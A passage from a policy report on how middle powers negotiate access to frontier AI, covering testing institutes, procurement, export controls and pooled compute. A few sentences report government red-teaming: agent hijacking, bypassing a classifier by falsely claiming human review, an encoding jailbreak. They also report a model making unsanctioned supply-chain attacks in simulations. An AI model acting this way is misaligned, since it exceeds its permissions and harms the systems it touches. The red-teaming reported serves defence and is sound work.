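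US approval explains the interruptions better. In the inequality, AISI's skill raises *b*, and a White House request raises *h*. A large enough *h* outweighs any benefit a foreign institute can offer. The home government can therefore stop access that an institute has earned through its skill, but government approval alone doesn't ensure that a developer will grant access.

The effect of regulation is the hardest to judge. Developers knew for months that the Commission's powers were coming. In May Regnier said the Commission would make sure it got Mythos, if needed, once enforcement began, so Anthropic may have made its June offer partly to avoid a formal demand. But the American order interrupted the talks, and without it ENISA might have had the model before August. ENISA also failed to get Mythos 5.1 even after the powers took effect. The law has not yet been tested by a formal demand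 for a model that Washington had asked the developer to withhold.

CEPS's *Why we have six months to regulate the AI* (2026) draws on ENISA's long wait to argue that the AI Act mostly contains the rules Europe needs, and that the AI Office should build its own ability to test models' hacking skills so that it doesn't have to rely on developers' accounts. An office that can test well would have more to offer willing developers, and its threat to use its Article 92 powers against unwilling ones would be more credible.

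These cases can't show how much each factor matters. They involve only two developers and three main governments, so there are fewer cases than possible explanations. The factors also overlap, because Britain had a skilled institute, a close alliance with the United States and early agreements with developers. Refusals may be missing from the record, since an agency that asks privately and is refused has little reason to announce it. Japan obtained Mythos to defend its networks, so its case offers little evidence about how a body gets a model for independent testing.

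### How many middle powers could demand evidence?

Few governments have anything like the EU's powers. Schwab and colleagues examined the rules of twenty middle-power jurisdictions, including the EU, as they stood on 30 July 2026. They looked for provisions on assessing systemic risks, evaluating models, prohibiting and detecting dangerous conduct, and reporting serious incidents.

| Finding | Jurisdictions out of 20 |
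|---|---|
| At least one provision in three or more of the four areas | 16 |
| At least one provision in all four areas | 11 |
| More than one provision in every area | 5 |
| A binding duty on a model developer concerning evaluation | 1 (the EU) |

Only 22 percent of the provisions are in binding law. The rest are in strategies, guidance and proposals, which may influence a developer but don't oblige it to hand anything over. Three-quarters of the binding legal instruments don't define general-purpose AI, so a developer could dispute whether they apply to its model.

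Most of the binding duties fall on organisations that use AI. A financial regulator, for example, may be able to make a bank explain how it checks a model's credit decisions. The bank can pass the regulator's questions to the developer, but it will get answers only if its contract entitles it to them or the developer chooses to help. Four in five of the public bodies in the survey had mandates that predate general-purpose AI, which helps explain why they supervise the users.

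The rules also tend to come into play only after a model is in use. They prohibit uses of AI nearly four times as often as they restrict what a system can do, and an authority enforcing rules against particular uses usually cannot investigate until misuse has occurred.

The survey counts minor and major reporting rules equally, and it records what laws provide for, not whether anyone enforces them. Its data end three days before the EU's enforcement powers began. Even where the law imposes no evaluation duty, a court or a data-protection authority may have other grounds for obtaining documents from a developer, but these are slow and narrow ways to learn about a model that is about to launch.

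Other states could benefit from the EU's powers without having any of their own, though Schwab and colleagues describe a disagreement about whether they would. One view is that developers can write extra documents for Europe and sell the same model elsewhere with minimal disclosure, because the documents cost little compared with the model. The opposing view is that the safety measures in the EU's code of practice apply to the model itself, and making a separate version for each market would be expensive. If a Commission evaluation led a developer to fix a dangerous flaw in its model, users in Kenya would probably get the fix too. But Kenyan officials might never see the test results, because the Commission has to protect developers' business secrets.

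## How test results change what a government can demand

A government that gets test results, from its own evaluators or another state's, can use them in four main ways:

- Judging a developer's claims about what a model can do and how safe it is.
- Setting purchase terms, which includes deciding not to buy.
- Warning domestic operators, such as hospitals and power companies, about new threats.
- Finding faults that the developer wants to fix.

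Test results most directly affect what a state gets from a supplier when the state uses them to judge the supplier's claims or set purchase terms, but the best-documented cases involve testers finding faults.

### What a test is worth to a buyer

Suppose a health ministry can buy a year's use of a model for 60, in millions of dollars. The model is equally likely to be worth 100 to the hospitals or, if doctors have to correct its mistakes, only 40. On average, buying it untested yields

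½ × 100 + ½ × 40 − 60 = 10

With a perfect test, the ministry would gain 40 by buying the good model and zero by refusing the bad one. The average gain is then 20, so the test is worth up to 10.

The test has this value only because the ministry can refuse to buy the model. If the hospitals have already switched off their old system, the ministry will buy the model whatever the result, so the test is worthless. The test is also worthless at a price of 35, because even the bad model is then worth buying.

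Real tests are sometimes wrong. If a test is right with probability *a* for both kinds of model, a ministry that follows it gains 30*a* − 10 on average.

| How often the test is right | Average gain from following it | Most the ministry should pay for it |
|---|---|---|
| Always | 20 | 10 |
| 90% | 17 | 7 |
| 80% | 14 | 4 |
| Two times in three | 10 | 0 |

A fallback makes testing more valuable. Suppose the ministry could instead run an open-weight model on domestic compute, for a net gain of 8. Without a test, it would still buy the closed model, whose expected gain is 10. With a perfect test, it would gain 40 half the time and 8 the other half, or 24 on average, so the test is now worth 14.

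A public test may not lower a negotiable price on average. Suppose the ministry and the developer have no fallback and split the model's value evenly. If the model is equally likely to be worth 100 or 40, they would price it at 35 without a test. After a public test, they would price a good model at 50 and a bad one at 20, which also averages 35. The price would match the model's value more closely, but the ministry would be no better off on average. The ministry could try publishing only bad results, but a developer that knows about the test will infer that an unpublished result was good. A public test of the ministry's substitute is more useful in negotiations, because a good result doesn't also raise the value of the developer's model.

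### Faults that developers want fixed

Between May and August 2025, AISI repeatedly attacked the safeguards meant to keep OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 from helping with biological misuse. OpenAI gave AISI prototypes of the safeguards, models with some guardrails removed, and the private reasoning of the models that monitor users. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports from AISI. In response, the company fixed parts of its products, corrected how it enforced its policies and retrained some classifiers.

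CAISI's testers found two software flaws in ChatGPT Agent. They combined these with an attack that hijacks the agent, and about half the time they could take control of the computer systems the agent was using. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

Anthropic also changed its defences in response to government testing. Testers got past an early classifier by falsely stating that a human had reviewed the material, and Anthropic patched the flaw. They also found a way of encoding harmful exchanges that worked on many different requests, so Anthropic redesigned the safeguard instead of just blocking that method, according to its *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025).

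Developers changed their behaviour in these cases. The accounts come mainly from the two companies, which published them on the same day, and AISI welcomed them in its own post. All three had reason to present the work as a success, but the companies describe specific faults and fixes.

It is less clear how much safer UK AISI made the models. It found vulnerabilities in every system it tested, though the effort needed to find them rose 40-fold between two models, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. Developers were also testing their own safeguards, in OpenAI's case for more than 5,000 hours, so nobody can say how much of the improvement was due to AISI.

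Under the bargaining formula, the state would get part of the value these fixes add. But AISI hands over its findings without asking for better prices or secure access in return. A threat to withhold its findings would not be very credible, because an unfixed flaw would leave British users exposed too.

The visible benefit to Britain is more cooperation from AI companies. In *Our 2025 year in review*, Beaumont (2025), writing as AISI's director, notes that the government's memoranda with Anthropic, OpenAI and Cohere all include commitments to work with the institute. AISI's usefulness may have helped to secure these commitments, but the commitments did not prevent British users from losing access to Fable 5 in June 2026.

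### Checking what developers claim

Test results can correct the impression that general benchmarks give. Clark (2026), a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote in *Import AI 465* that Kimi K3 typically matched or trailed Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on the tests used for the main closed models, and also noticed some brittleness. UK AISI and CAISI then found Kimi K3 far behind the leading American models at hacking. A ministry choosing a model for security work could use that result to reject a claim that Kimi K3 matches those models.

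The result did not visibly change what Moonshot did. The company published the weights in late July as planned.

On 28 September 2026, more than three weeks after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, AISI reported that in simulations the model made unsanctioned attacks on the software supply chain more often than earlier OpenAI models did. A cautious buyer could respond by giving the model fewer permissions. There is no public evidence that OpenAI changed Astra or restricted its use because of this result.

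A test result is more likely to change a model if it arrives early. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* points out that AISI did not test Mythos 5.1 while Anthropic could still change the safeguards before launch.

### From results to purchase terms

A buyer could turn test results into contract terms. For example, a health ministry could ask for the right to test each new version of a model and keep the old one if the new one does worse. Or it could ask for a refund if the model makes more errors than it did in the tests. Such terms would preserve the buyer's option to refuse, which gives testing its value.

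The United States has taken the clearest step toward using test results in government purchasing. According to NIST, the standards agency that houses CAISI, the centre has a memorandum with the General Services Administration, which handles purchasing for the federal government. CAISI will support evaluation at the procurement stage for USAi, a federal AI platform. No published example shows a supplier changing its price or contract as a result. Britain's AISI does not yet have a similar role in procurement.

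The link between testing and better negotiated terms is an inference, because no public case shows a middle power getting a lower price, a longer notice period or guaranteed continued access because of what its evaluators found. Some governments may have obtained such terms in confidential contracts. UK AISI's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* gives two purposes for its work with developers: to help governments understand AI's risks and to help developers improve their security. AISI does not list better terms for Britain among its aims.

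### American tests of Chinese models

The US government has used test results more openly in policy, but to promote its own country's industry. NIST reports that in September 2025 CAISI published an evaluation of three DeepSeek models and four American ones on 19 benchmarks. In that evaluation, OpenAI's GPT-5 mini cost 35 percent less on average than DeepSeek's best model, according to Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025).

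Commerce Secretary Lutnick said the evaluation showed that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI is "dangerous and shortsighted". A European minister could make the same argument against relying on American models. CAISI was more careful. It called the results preliminary and did not claim that any model was superior in general, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Report Finds American AI Dominates, DeepSeek Lags*.

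Darin LaHood, a Republican congressman, hoped the evaluation would win support for a bill to ban DeepSeek from government devices. In October 2026 the Department of Homeland Security ordered federal civilian agencies to keep DeepSeek's technology off their IT systems, according to *DHS Blocks China-Based DeepSeek From Federal IT Systems* (House Select Committee on the CCP, 2026). The order came more than a year after the evaluation, and no public evidence shows that it was based on test results. Gonzalez (2026), in *Washington bans DeepSeek from government agencies*, links the order to American complaints about distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers.

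Politics seems to have mattered more than test results in US decisions about restricting Chinese models. Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) reports that officials considered several restrictions in 2025, including security advisories and liability rules for companies that hosted the models. Colleagues who wanted less regulation stopped all of these efforts. Some of them later left, and support for a ban grew. *The US almost blacklisted DeepSeek for contributing to China’s military and intelligence* (Collins, 2026) reports that the White House also held back from blacklisting DeepSeek because it wanted to avoid raising tensions with China.

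The evaluation had no obvious effect on DeepSeek, which later released a new model that CAISI tested in April 2026. Many buyers were not deterred either. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that Chinese open-weight models were already widely used across the American economy because they are cheap, flexible and perform near the frontier. The ban may influence buyers more than the test did. Experts expect it to affect which models software firms and cloud providers choose, according to The Star's *Washington’s DeepSeek ban may deter US firms from adopting Chinese AI models* (2026). A smaller government's ban would probably have much less effect, because fewer suppliers depend on its business.

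*Test, Standardize, Restrict* (Remler, 2026) proposes tying restrictions on Chinese models to testing, which would give suppliers a standard to meet, and opposes both a general ban and ignoring the models' risks. But the House committee warns that Chinese models can behave differently in ways that ordinary evaluations may miss, so a model could pass the tests and still be unsafe.

### Warnings at home

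A government can warn its own hospitals and companies without a developer's help. When AISI reported in July 2026 that open-weight models were only months behind closed ones at hacking, it told defenders they had "a short window to prepare" before today's strongest hacking abilities could be available without the safeguards on closed models. AISI had also recommended security best practices after testing Mythos, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Finds 400+ Vulnerabilities in AI Hackathons*.

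In May 2026, the department that houses AISI reported that ministers had warned businesses to act on AI-driven threats and that the government was providing £90 million for cyber resilience (DSIT, 2026). The warning followed AISI's Mythos results by about a month, but it is unclear whether the results prompted it. Ministers had other reasons for concern, since the department also cites a survey in which 43 percent of businesses had suffered a breach or attack in the past year.

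Expertise in using the models can help more directly. British government teams used AI models to search public code from nine departments and identified 407 weaknesses, *Infosecurity Magazine* reports. The total includes flaws the departments already knew about. The teams fixed every critical or high-risk weakness they judged exploitable. They needed access to capable models to carry out the search.

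None of this changed a developer's behaviour. It may indirectly help a state in a dispute, because a government with less vulnerable networks can safely wait longer for access to the best defensive model.

### Can middle powers steer American developers?

Leicht argues in *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong* that middle powers can have little influence on how American companies develop AI. A developer that finds a foreign rule burdensome can ask the US administration for help and use its own economic weight to avoid the rule. Leicht thinks that using access to a large market to impose rules worked best when few politicians were paying attention. AI is now too prominent for officials in Brussels to introduce such rules quietly, and European governments have to fear retaliation.

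Leicht also objects that a state has limited leverage over the United States, and using it to make frontier models safer for the whole world leaves less for the state's own interests. Leicht would rather middle powers prepare for AI-enabled crime and attacks, develop defensive technology, and plan for the loss of jobs and tax revenue to American developers.

The White House's hold on AISI's testing in September 2026 fits this argument. AISI also has no power to stop a release, though it could tell ministers, the developer and the public if it judged a model too dangerous. The EU has stronger powers but has not yet tested them against Washington.

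The repaired safeguards show that a foreign government can still influence developers. OpenAI and Anthropic accepted AISI's advice because it helped them do something they already wanted. There is much less evidence that testers can persuade a developer to act against its commercial interest, such as by delaying a launch. Leicht's criticism is therefore strongest against plans to force changes on developers.

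Leicht's alternative also requires evaluators, because a government cannot prepare well for AI-enabled attacks unless someone can tell it what attackers' models can do. That expertise would be useful even if no American developer changed a model because of it.

### Does reliance on goodwill soften criticism?

If an institute softened its findings to keep its access, outsiders would struggle to notice, because they cannot see what it would have written if its access were not at risk.

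AISI's recent conduct counts against the more serious version of this worry. After AISI disclosed the July incident, OpenAI thanked the institute and said it looked forward to continuing the collaboration. Four days after Politico reported the White House's request to withhold new models from AISI, the institute published its critical result on Astra, even though it had unusually strong reasons at that point to keep OpenAI's goodwill. Its access returned 13 days later.

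Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 without AISI four weeks after the institute disclosed the July incident. The available evidence points to pressure from Washington as the reason, although the timing could look like punishment for the disclosure.

These cases cannot rule out milder self-censorship. AISI could hardly have hidden the July incident, because its tests had affected people and organisations outside the institute. It would have been easier to leave out a minor embarrassing result that only the evaluators and the developer knew about.

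An evaluation body's own government can also influence what it publishes. CAISI included results on censorship when it evaluated Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking in late 2025. Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, cites reports that CAISI has since stopped publishing such results, and asked Lutnick why CAISI had been blocked from releasing assessments. Khanna also complained about turnover in CAISI's leadership. Collin Burns lost the top job after four days in April, and his successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months. Khanna is a political opponent of the administration and relies partly on press reports, but a foreign government that uses CAISI's results should still consider what CAISI may have left out.

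### A neutral tester

Cavanaugh and Camilleri think AISI could act as an "honest broker" because it belongs to neither AI superpower. If the United States and China agreed to limit some kinds of AI development, each would distrust inspectors sent by the other, but both might accept skilled testers from a third country.

Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI* (2026) offers about $10 million for research and other projects on middle powers. The possible roles it lists for these countries include independent evaluation and verifying agreements. Leicht is one of the programme's advisers, although it also invites work on using leverage to make AI safer, which is close to the approach Leicht criticises.

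Neutral testing could give a state bargaining power with developers' home governments as well as with developers, because if Washington and Beijing reached an agreement on AI, they would need the state's help to make it work. No such agreement exists yet, and verifying one would probably also require inspectors to check how each side was using its data centres.

China may not see Britain as neutral, because AISI tests Chinese models jointly with CAISI and runs exercises with British national-security agencies. Singapore might be easier for China and the United States to accept, since it brought researchers from both countries together to agree on priorities for AI safety research.

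## Pooling compute and testing, and what smaller states can do

Few middle powers can afford both a useful computing cluster and a strong evaluation body, and smaller states struggle to afford either. Governments could share the costs and negotiate as a group. So far they have cooperated mainly on test methods and declarations, partly because a developer or its home government can gain by dealing with each state separately.

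### Why states might negotiate together

Building a test suite or training a model costs the same whether one government uses it or ten do. *Can mid-sized economies come together to build frontier AI?* therefore proposes that countries share the cost of training and run the finished model separately, so that each keeps control of its sensitive uses.

States that cooperate also stop bidding against each other. In the hosting example, a rival site cut the host's result from 75 to 60. Two hosts that agreed not to undercut each other could recover those 15 points, but only one would get the campus, and the other would want compensation.

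A group also has a larger market to withhold. Suppose two states each buy access worth 100, with a fallback of 20 each. If one leaves, the developer can earn 10 by serving someone else. If both leave at once, it can't find enough new customers and still earns only 10. Negotiating together, the states get

40 + (200 − 40 − 10)/2 = 115

or 57.5 each, compared with 55 alone. The gain is small because bargaining together takes away only 10 of the developer's replacement income, and the states get half of that. The gain would disappear if the developer could replace both customers as easily as one, which is likely while computing power is scarce.

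### How a developer can split two states

Suppose the two states, A and B, could build a shared cluster that raises each one's fallback from 20 to 60. It costs 30 a year, and a cluster for one state would cost nearly as much. If they split the cost, each gets 75 from its deal with the developer and pays 15, which leaves 60. Neither would build one alone, because that would leave it with only about 45.

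The developer would lose 40 if the cluster went ahead, so it offers A a separate deal worth 62 on condition that A stays out.

| | State A | State B | Developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| No cluster | 55 | 55 | 90 |
| Shared cluster | 60 | 60 | 50 |
| A takes the separate deal, B builds nothing | 62 | 55 | 83 |
| A takes the separate deal, B builds alone | 62 | 45 | 63 |

A accepts and B gives up. The two states together end up with 117 instead of 120, and the developer has 33 more than it would with the cluster. B could offer to pay more of the cost to keep A in, but B gains only 5 from the cluster and cannot outbid a developer that would lose 40 if it were built.

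The risk of revocation makes A harder to buy off. If A expects a one-in-five chance of losing the model, the developer has to offer a little over 66. That offer is still worthwhile for the developer in any year without a revocation.

The developer has no reason to pay A to leave if both states have already paid for the cluster and cannot get their money back, because the cluster will then open whatever A does.

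Free riding can stop a joint project even when nobody interferes. Suppose a public test of an open-weight substitute costs 8 and improves the terms for each of two states by 5. Both would gain if they shared the cost, but each would rather read the report after the other has paid for the test.

States also disagree about where to put a shared cluster and who should control it. The host government could take physical control of the machines, while the other members would have only a contract. If members were cut off from other compute, they would all need the cluster at the same time. *Programmable Sovereignty* therefore advises governments to agree on access, audits and dispute resolution before they build anything.

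### The network of evaluation institutes

Testing has produced the most practical cooperation. Ten members formed an international network of AI safety institutes in November 2024: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, Britain and the United States. Kenya is the only African member, and there are none from Latin America. The UK government press release *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* announced that the network had become the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator.

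In the first joint test, American, British and Singaporean teams ran Meta's open-weight model Llama-3.1 405B on three public question sets. Singapore AISI's *A pilot testing exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* reports that the teams met weekly and recorded their settings, such as the randomness allowed in answers and the maximum answer length. They used two test platforms, Inspect and Moonshot (unrelated to the Chinese developer), partly to learn how to make such tools work together.

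Singapore, Japan and Britain led the second exercise, which tested whether models follow safety rules equally well in different languages. Kenya took part, according to Australia's Department of Industry's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025). The same three countries led a third exercise, this one on AI agents. It covered leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity, according to the department's *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025).

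In July 2026 the members met in Seoul and completed their first guide to good practice for independent evaluators. According to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the guide covers choosing goals and benchmarks, making results comparable, getting a model to perform at its best, and keeping records.

This work saves a small institute money, because the institute can rely on another member's result if it knows how that member ran the test. The work does not help anyone get access to a closed model. The first exercise used weights that anybody could download, and none of the guide's topics is about access. The United States is a member of the network, yet in September 2026 the White House reportedly asked developers to withhold new models from the British institute that coordinates it.

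### Pax Silica

The US government has organised a larger group around the AI supply chain. Seven countries, including Britain, Japan, South Korea and Singapore, signed the Pax Silica Declaration in December 2025. By August 2026 it had 25 signatories, and 35 countries had signed a separate statement on AI opportunities, according to ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica’s Evolution* (2026).

The *Pax Silica Declaration* encourages partnerships on minerals, energy, chips, data centres and "frontier foundation models". Its signatories say they will "endeavor to provide access to trusted partners to the full stack" of AI technology. This is weaker than an obligation, and the text sets no notice period, price or remedy. The signatories also want to cooperate on enforcing their policies to protect sensitive technologies, which gives Washington grounds to ask for help with its export controls.

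The Carnegie Endowment (2026) saw the promise of access as a reversal of the AI Diffusion rule, and noted in March that Washington had attached no licensing requirement to it "yet". The June order imposed one on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Britain, Japan and South Korea lost access to both models even though they had signed the Pax Silica declaration. The European Commission signed for the EU on 25 June (European Commission, *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration*, 2026), when no European customer could use either model.

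Ten governments signed a further declaration in San Francisco on 15 November: Australia, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Qatar, Singapore, the United Arab Emirates, Britain and the United States. They proposed five working groups, including one on adopting advanced AI. The State Department had announced a $250 million fund in March, but Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) could not establish how much of it Congress had approved or the department had spent.

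Pax Silica also does little to unite its members as buyers. Bean, in *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, describes a hub-and-spoke model in which the United States combines the declaration with bilateral agreements. Bean thinks this flexibility lets the United States draw on each partner's strengths. It also lets the United States offer each partner separate terms, as the developer does in the two-state example. A partner with something scarce, such as South Korea with its memory chips, can still use the meetings to press for dependable access, but it would be negotiating for itself.

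### What governments have signed and what works

Canada and Germany formed a smaller partnership in February 2026, when they signed a declaration of intent on AI and launched a Sovereign Technology Alliance. Two governments can agree on a site or a budget more easily than 25 can, but a declaration of intent creates no computing capacity. Their companies may provide a more practical link. In *The Moonshot*, Leicht (2026) lists Canada's Cohere and Germany's Aleph Alpha as one organisation and counts it among the teams that a larger allied project could absorb.

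| Arrangement | What governments have signed or announced | What already works |
|---|---|---|
| Network of evaluation institutes | Ten members; commitment to shared methods | Three joint tests and a common guide |
| Pax Silica | 25 signatories by August 2026; a $250 million fund; five working groups | Few tangible results, in Bean's view |
| Canada–Germany alliance | Declaration of intent | Depends on later projects |
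| EuroHPC JU | Up to seven AI gigafactories | JUPITER and other shared supercomputers |

EuroHPC JU has gone furthest in pooling hardware. Its members already shared institutions, a budget and courts that can enforce agreements between them, which a new coalition spread over several continents would lack.

### An allied frontier developer

Leicht's proposal is much more ambitious. A group of democracies would pay for a new company to train frontier models of its own, at a cost of roughly $500 billion over four years. Leicht gives rough estimates for the parts:

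| Item | Billions of dollars |
|---|---|
| About 3 million of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips, with data centres | 275–300 |
| Energy subsidies, payments to host regions and other ways to keep public support | 80 |
| Staff | 65 |
| Computing power to use before the data centres open | 25 |
| Buying existing AI companies | 25 |
| Electricity, grid improvements and power stations | 13 |
| American AI agents for the first 18 months | 3 |
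| Total | 486–511 |

The total is hundreds of times the $1–3 billion that Woodward and Rogoyski allow for training one frontier model in late 2027. Most of the difference comes from a developer's work outside the final training run, which includes running many experiments and using its own AI agents for research. Leicht also includes about 3,000 technical staff, whom the project would have to pay in cash because it could not offer shares as valuable as those of American developers.

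*Can mid-sized economies come together to build frontier AI?* is more optimistic about talent, reporting that 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from or work in countries other than the United States and China. The 87 include people who left for California years ago, and Leicht's budget gives a rough idea of what it would cost to bring them back.

Leicht thinks the EU, Canada and Australia are the most likely founders. Britain, Japan and South Korea depend more on American security guarantees, and Washington could offer any of them data centres and an exemption from export controls in return for staying out. But Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) calls for Britain to help advance cooperation among middle powers. To hold the group together, Leicht proposes that members commit most of their money and infrastructure in a form they can't take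 back if they leave. The two-state example uses the same remedy, but here parliaments would have to approve payments far larger than a share of one cluster.

The project would also need American chips to compete with American developers. If Washington refused to sell them, Leicht proposes that the coalition restrict its own exports, such as the chipmaking machines that only the Dutch company ASML can make. Nvidia would then have a reason to argue for the project in Washington. The threat might work, but members would be using their best leverage to protect an uncertain project rather than to secure access to existing models.

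Leicht recognises these difficulties and does not expect governments to go ahead. He also argues that a project that ended up a few months behind the frontier would not be worth its cost, since a state would need its own developer only if Washington had restricted access to the best models. This argument is persuasive for military or cybersecurity uses. It applies less to hospitals, which can do much of their work with a slightly older model, but open-weight models already meet that need for a tiny fraction of the price.

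### A shared minimum of compute

*Programmable Sovereignty*, by Alicia García-Herrero and Soumitra Dutta, proposes sharing much less. It compares pooled compute to a spare wheel. The pool would be enough to keep critical work running and evaluate models after a supplier withdraws, but members would still buy American chips and models in normal times.

García-Herrero and Dutta compare seven large economies and find that those best at governing AI are rarely the ones that make its components. The EU leads on five of seven measures of governance but is weak on nine of eleven layers of production. Taiwan leads in making chips but scores at the bottom on every governance measure. They conclude that each member of a joint effort should contribute what it does best, as the countries behind the aircraft maker Airbus did. They say Airbus was a success but not a typical case.

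The main objection to pooling is that members have reason to leave once it has helped them. A state that builds enough compute for its own emergencies can refuse to share it and still benefit from the group's reputation as a large market. García-Herrero and Dutta leave this problem open. Common rules and published measures of each member's contribution would make free riding more visible, but someone would still have to punish it.

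The pool would also leave members dependent on Washington, since most of its chips would be American. But it could keep services running for months, and its modest size makes it easier to pay for and less provocative to the US government than a rival frontier developer.

### Four strategies for a middle power

Chatham House sets out four strategies that a middle power can follow, alone or with others.

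| Strategy | What the state does | Example | Main objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialise | Becomes indispensable in one part of the supply chain | The Netherlands, through ASML | Nobody knows which niche will matter in ten years |
| Align | Commits to one superpower in return for access | United Arab Emirates | The superpower can change its priorities |
| Share | Pools money, rules and buying power with others | European Union | Members remain free to make separate deals and still depend on American clouds |
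| Hedge | Combines several foreign suppliers with some domestic capacity | Japan, Singapore | It takes scarce expertise and can make every side suspicious |

Specialising is the most likely of the four to influence Washington, because it gives the United States something to lose. But few states can build a company like ASML, and a promising company can be sold before it gives its country any leverage. Chatham House regards Google's purchase of the British company DeepMind in 2014, for more than $500 million, as a major strategic loss for Britain.

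Chatham House presents the UAE as a state that aligned from a position of strength and gained access to advanced models. The published terms of the Abu Dhabi campus only partly support this, because they include nationwide access to ChatGPT but don't guarantee access to OpenAI's newest models. Hedging through contracts with several American developers gives no protection if Washington restricts all of them, a weakness the table leaves out.

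### Singapore's testing niche

Singapore has the money and expertise that most smaller states lack, but its home market is tiny. It has chosen to specialise in testing. It helps lead the network's joint exercises, has issued a four-step guide to testing AI agents, and has started an accreditation programme for private testing firms, according to Telecompaper's *Singapore launches AI testing framework and cyber resilience taskforce*.

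Developers value this work enough to sign agreements. On 12 June 2026, Microsoft signed one on testing frontier models (Lee, 2026, *Singapore, Microsoft to explore ways to test the safety of frontier AI*). Anthropic followed on 14 October with a memorandum on evaluating its models and helping the government adopt them.

Singapore had other attractions for Anthropic. Its sovereign wealth fund, GIC, led a $30 billion funding round for the company in February. Its people use Claude nearly six times as much as expected for the country's population, and more than 1,500 officers in its government technology agency write software with Claude Code. Yet Michael Sellitto, Anthropic's regional head of policy, said that Singapore does not get priority access to unreleased models (Koh, 2026, *Anthropic to work with Singapore to evaluate AI models for safety*).

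Singapore's case shows a limit on what a smaller state can expect. Its skilled testers, large investment and enthusiastic customers brought it an office, technical exchanges and a promise that the company would share information about cyber incidents as fast as it responsibly can, but not the early access that Britain had. Singapore may have got other concessions in private. Its heavy use of Claude also weakens its position, because its software teams would find it harder to leave.

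Singapore has also tried to get other states to join it in requesting information. On 13 October, its coordinating minister for national security, K Shanmugam, said that Singapore and several other countries had asked frontier developers for more transparency (AsiaOne, *Govt seeking co-operation with frontier AI firms on transparency and early warning*, 2026). Two weeks later, at an online leaders' meeting hosted by Norway and Finland, Prime Minister Lawrence Wong proposed an international pilot for reporting AI incidents (AsiaOne, *PM Wong proposes international AI incident-reporting pilot to strengthen frontier AI safety*, 2026).

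The pilot would be voluntary and start with shared incident categories and a secure way to report incidents. The hosts promised talks among experts but set no timetable, according to EconoTimes' *Wong Proposes Voluntary Pilot to Share Cross-Border AI Incident Reports* (2026). If the pilot goes ahead, a small state could learn about a failure in another country before its own hospitals repeat it, though developers could still choose not to disclose their own incidents.

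### What Kenya could afford

Kenya has much less money, and its attempt to attract a large data centre has stalled. But it belongs to the testing network and can use other members' work. A Kenyan team could write several hundred health questions in Swahili, use Inspect to run them on a few cheap models and have local doctors grade the answers. British or Japanese testers could not easily do this for Kenya, and the results would also be useful to Kenya's neighbours.

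France's evaluation institute has published advice that suits such a team. As UK AISI summarises it, evaluators with few resources should first ask which decision a test will inform and what result would change it, then start with a light test and run more thorough ones only if it finds something. For example, a health ministry choosing between two models for rural clinics needs the Swahili test far more than a simulated attack on a company network.

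Shared inference would cost more, but states could save money by sharing spare capacity. Suppose five countries each need one copy of Kimi K3 for essential services, and each wants a second copy in case the first fails. At 64 GPUs per copy, they need 640 GPUs, which would cost about £26 million at Isambard-AI's price. If they share a site and keep one spare copy between them, they need 384 GPUs and pay about £16 million, or just over £3 million each.

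The five governments can share one spare copy because two copies seldom break down at the same time. Each still needs its own copy, since all five would need one at once if a developer withdrew its model. The spare would be useless if the whole site lost power. Four of the governments would also depend on the host's electricity, courts and goodwill, so they would need an agreement on who gets priority before they bought the machines.

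Neighbouring governments could buy jointly without building anything, using one contract that guarantees notice before a withdrawal, the right to test each new version, and help with moving to another supplier. Sharing lawyers and testers would save each government money, even if the developer gave no discount. Together, they could also promise more revenue than one government could alone, which might interest a developer or a data-centre investor. Each government would have to decide whether to cover the bill if another stopped paying.

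### Which options give leverage?

Not all of these options change what either side would lose without a deal.

| Option | With a developer | With the home government |
|---|---|---|
| Shared inference | Some leverage on price for routine work, if the substitute is ready | Less damage from a cut-off, but little reason for Washington to avoid one |
| Borrowed test tools | Better choice of models; leverage only if the state can refuse to buy | None |
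| Joint procurement | Leverage on price and contract terms, if members don't make separate deals | Little |
| Specialist testing | Technical cooperation and perhaps some goodwill | Little, unless Washington needs the testers |
| Shared incident reports | Earlier warnings for hospitals and other users | None |

For most smaller states, joint procurement and shared inference are the options that could improve terms. They work best together, because a group of buyers with a tested substitute can credibly turn an offer down. Borrowed tools and incident reports mainly make services better and safer, which is reason enough to have them because they cost little.

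A state's influence over the home government usually comes from an asset that has little to do with AI expertise, such as Panama's canal. The State Department wants to start an AI-based system for verifying cargo in Panama, with up to $50 million in funding, and Bean notes that such tracking could help enforce export controls on AI chips. This gives Washington a reason to want Panama's cooperation, and Panama could ask for dependable access to AI models in return. The proposal, as Bureaucracy Times describes it, offers faster processing for approved cargo.
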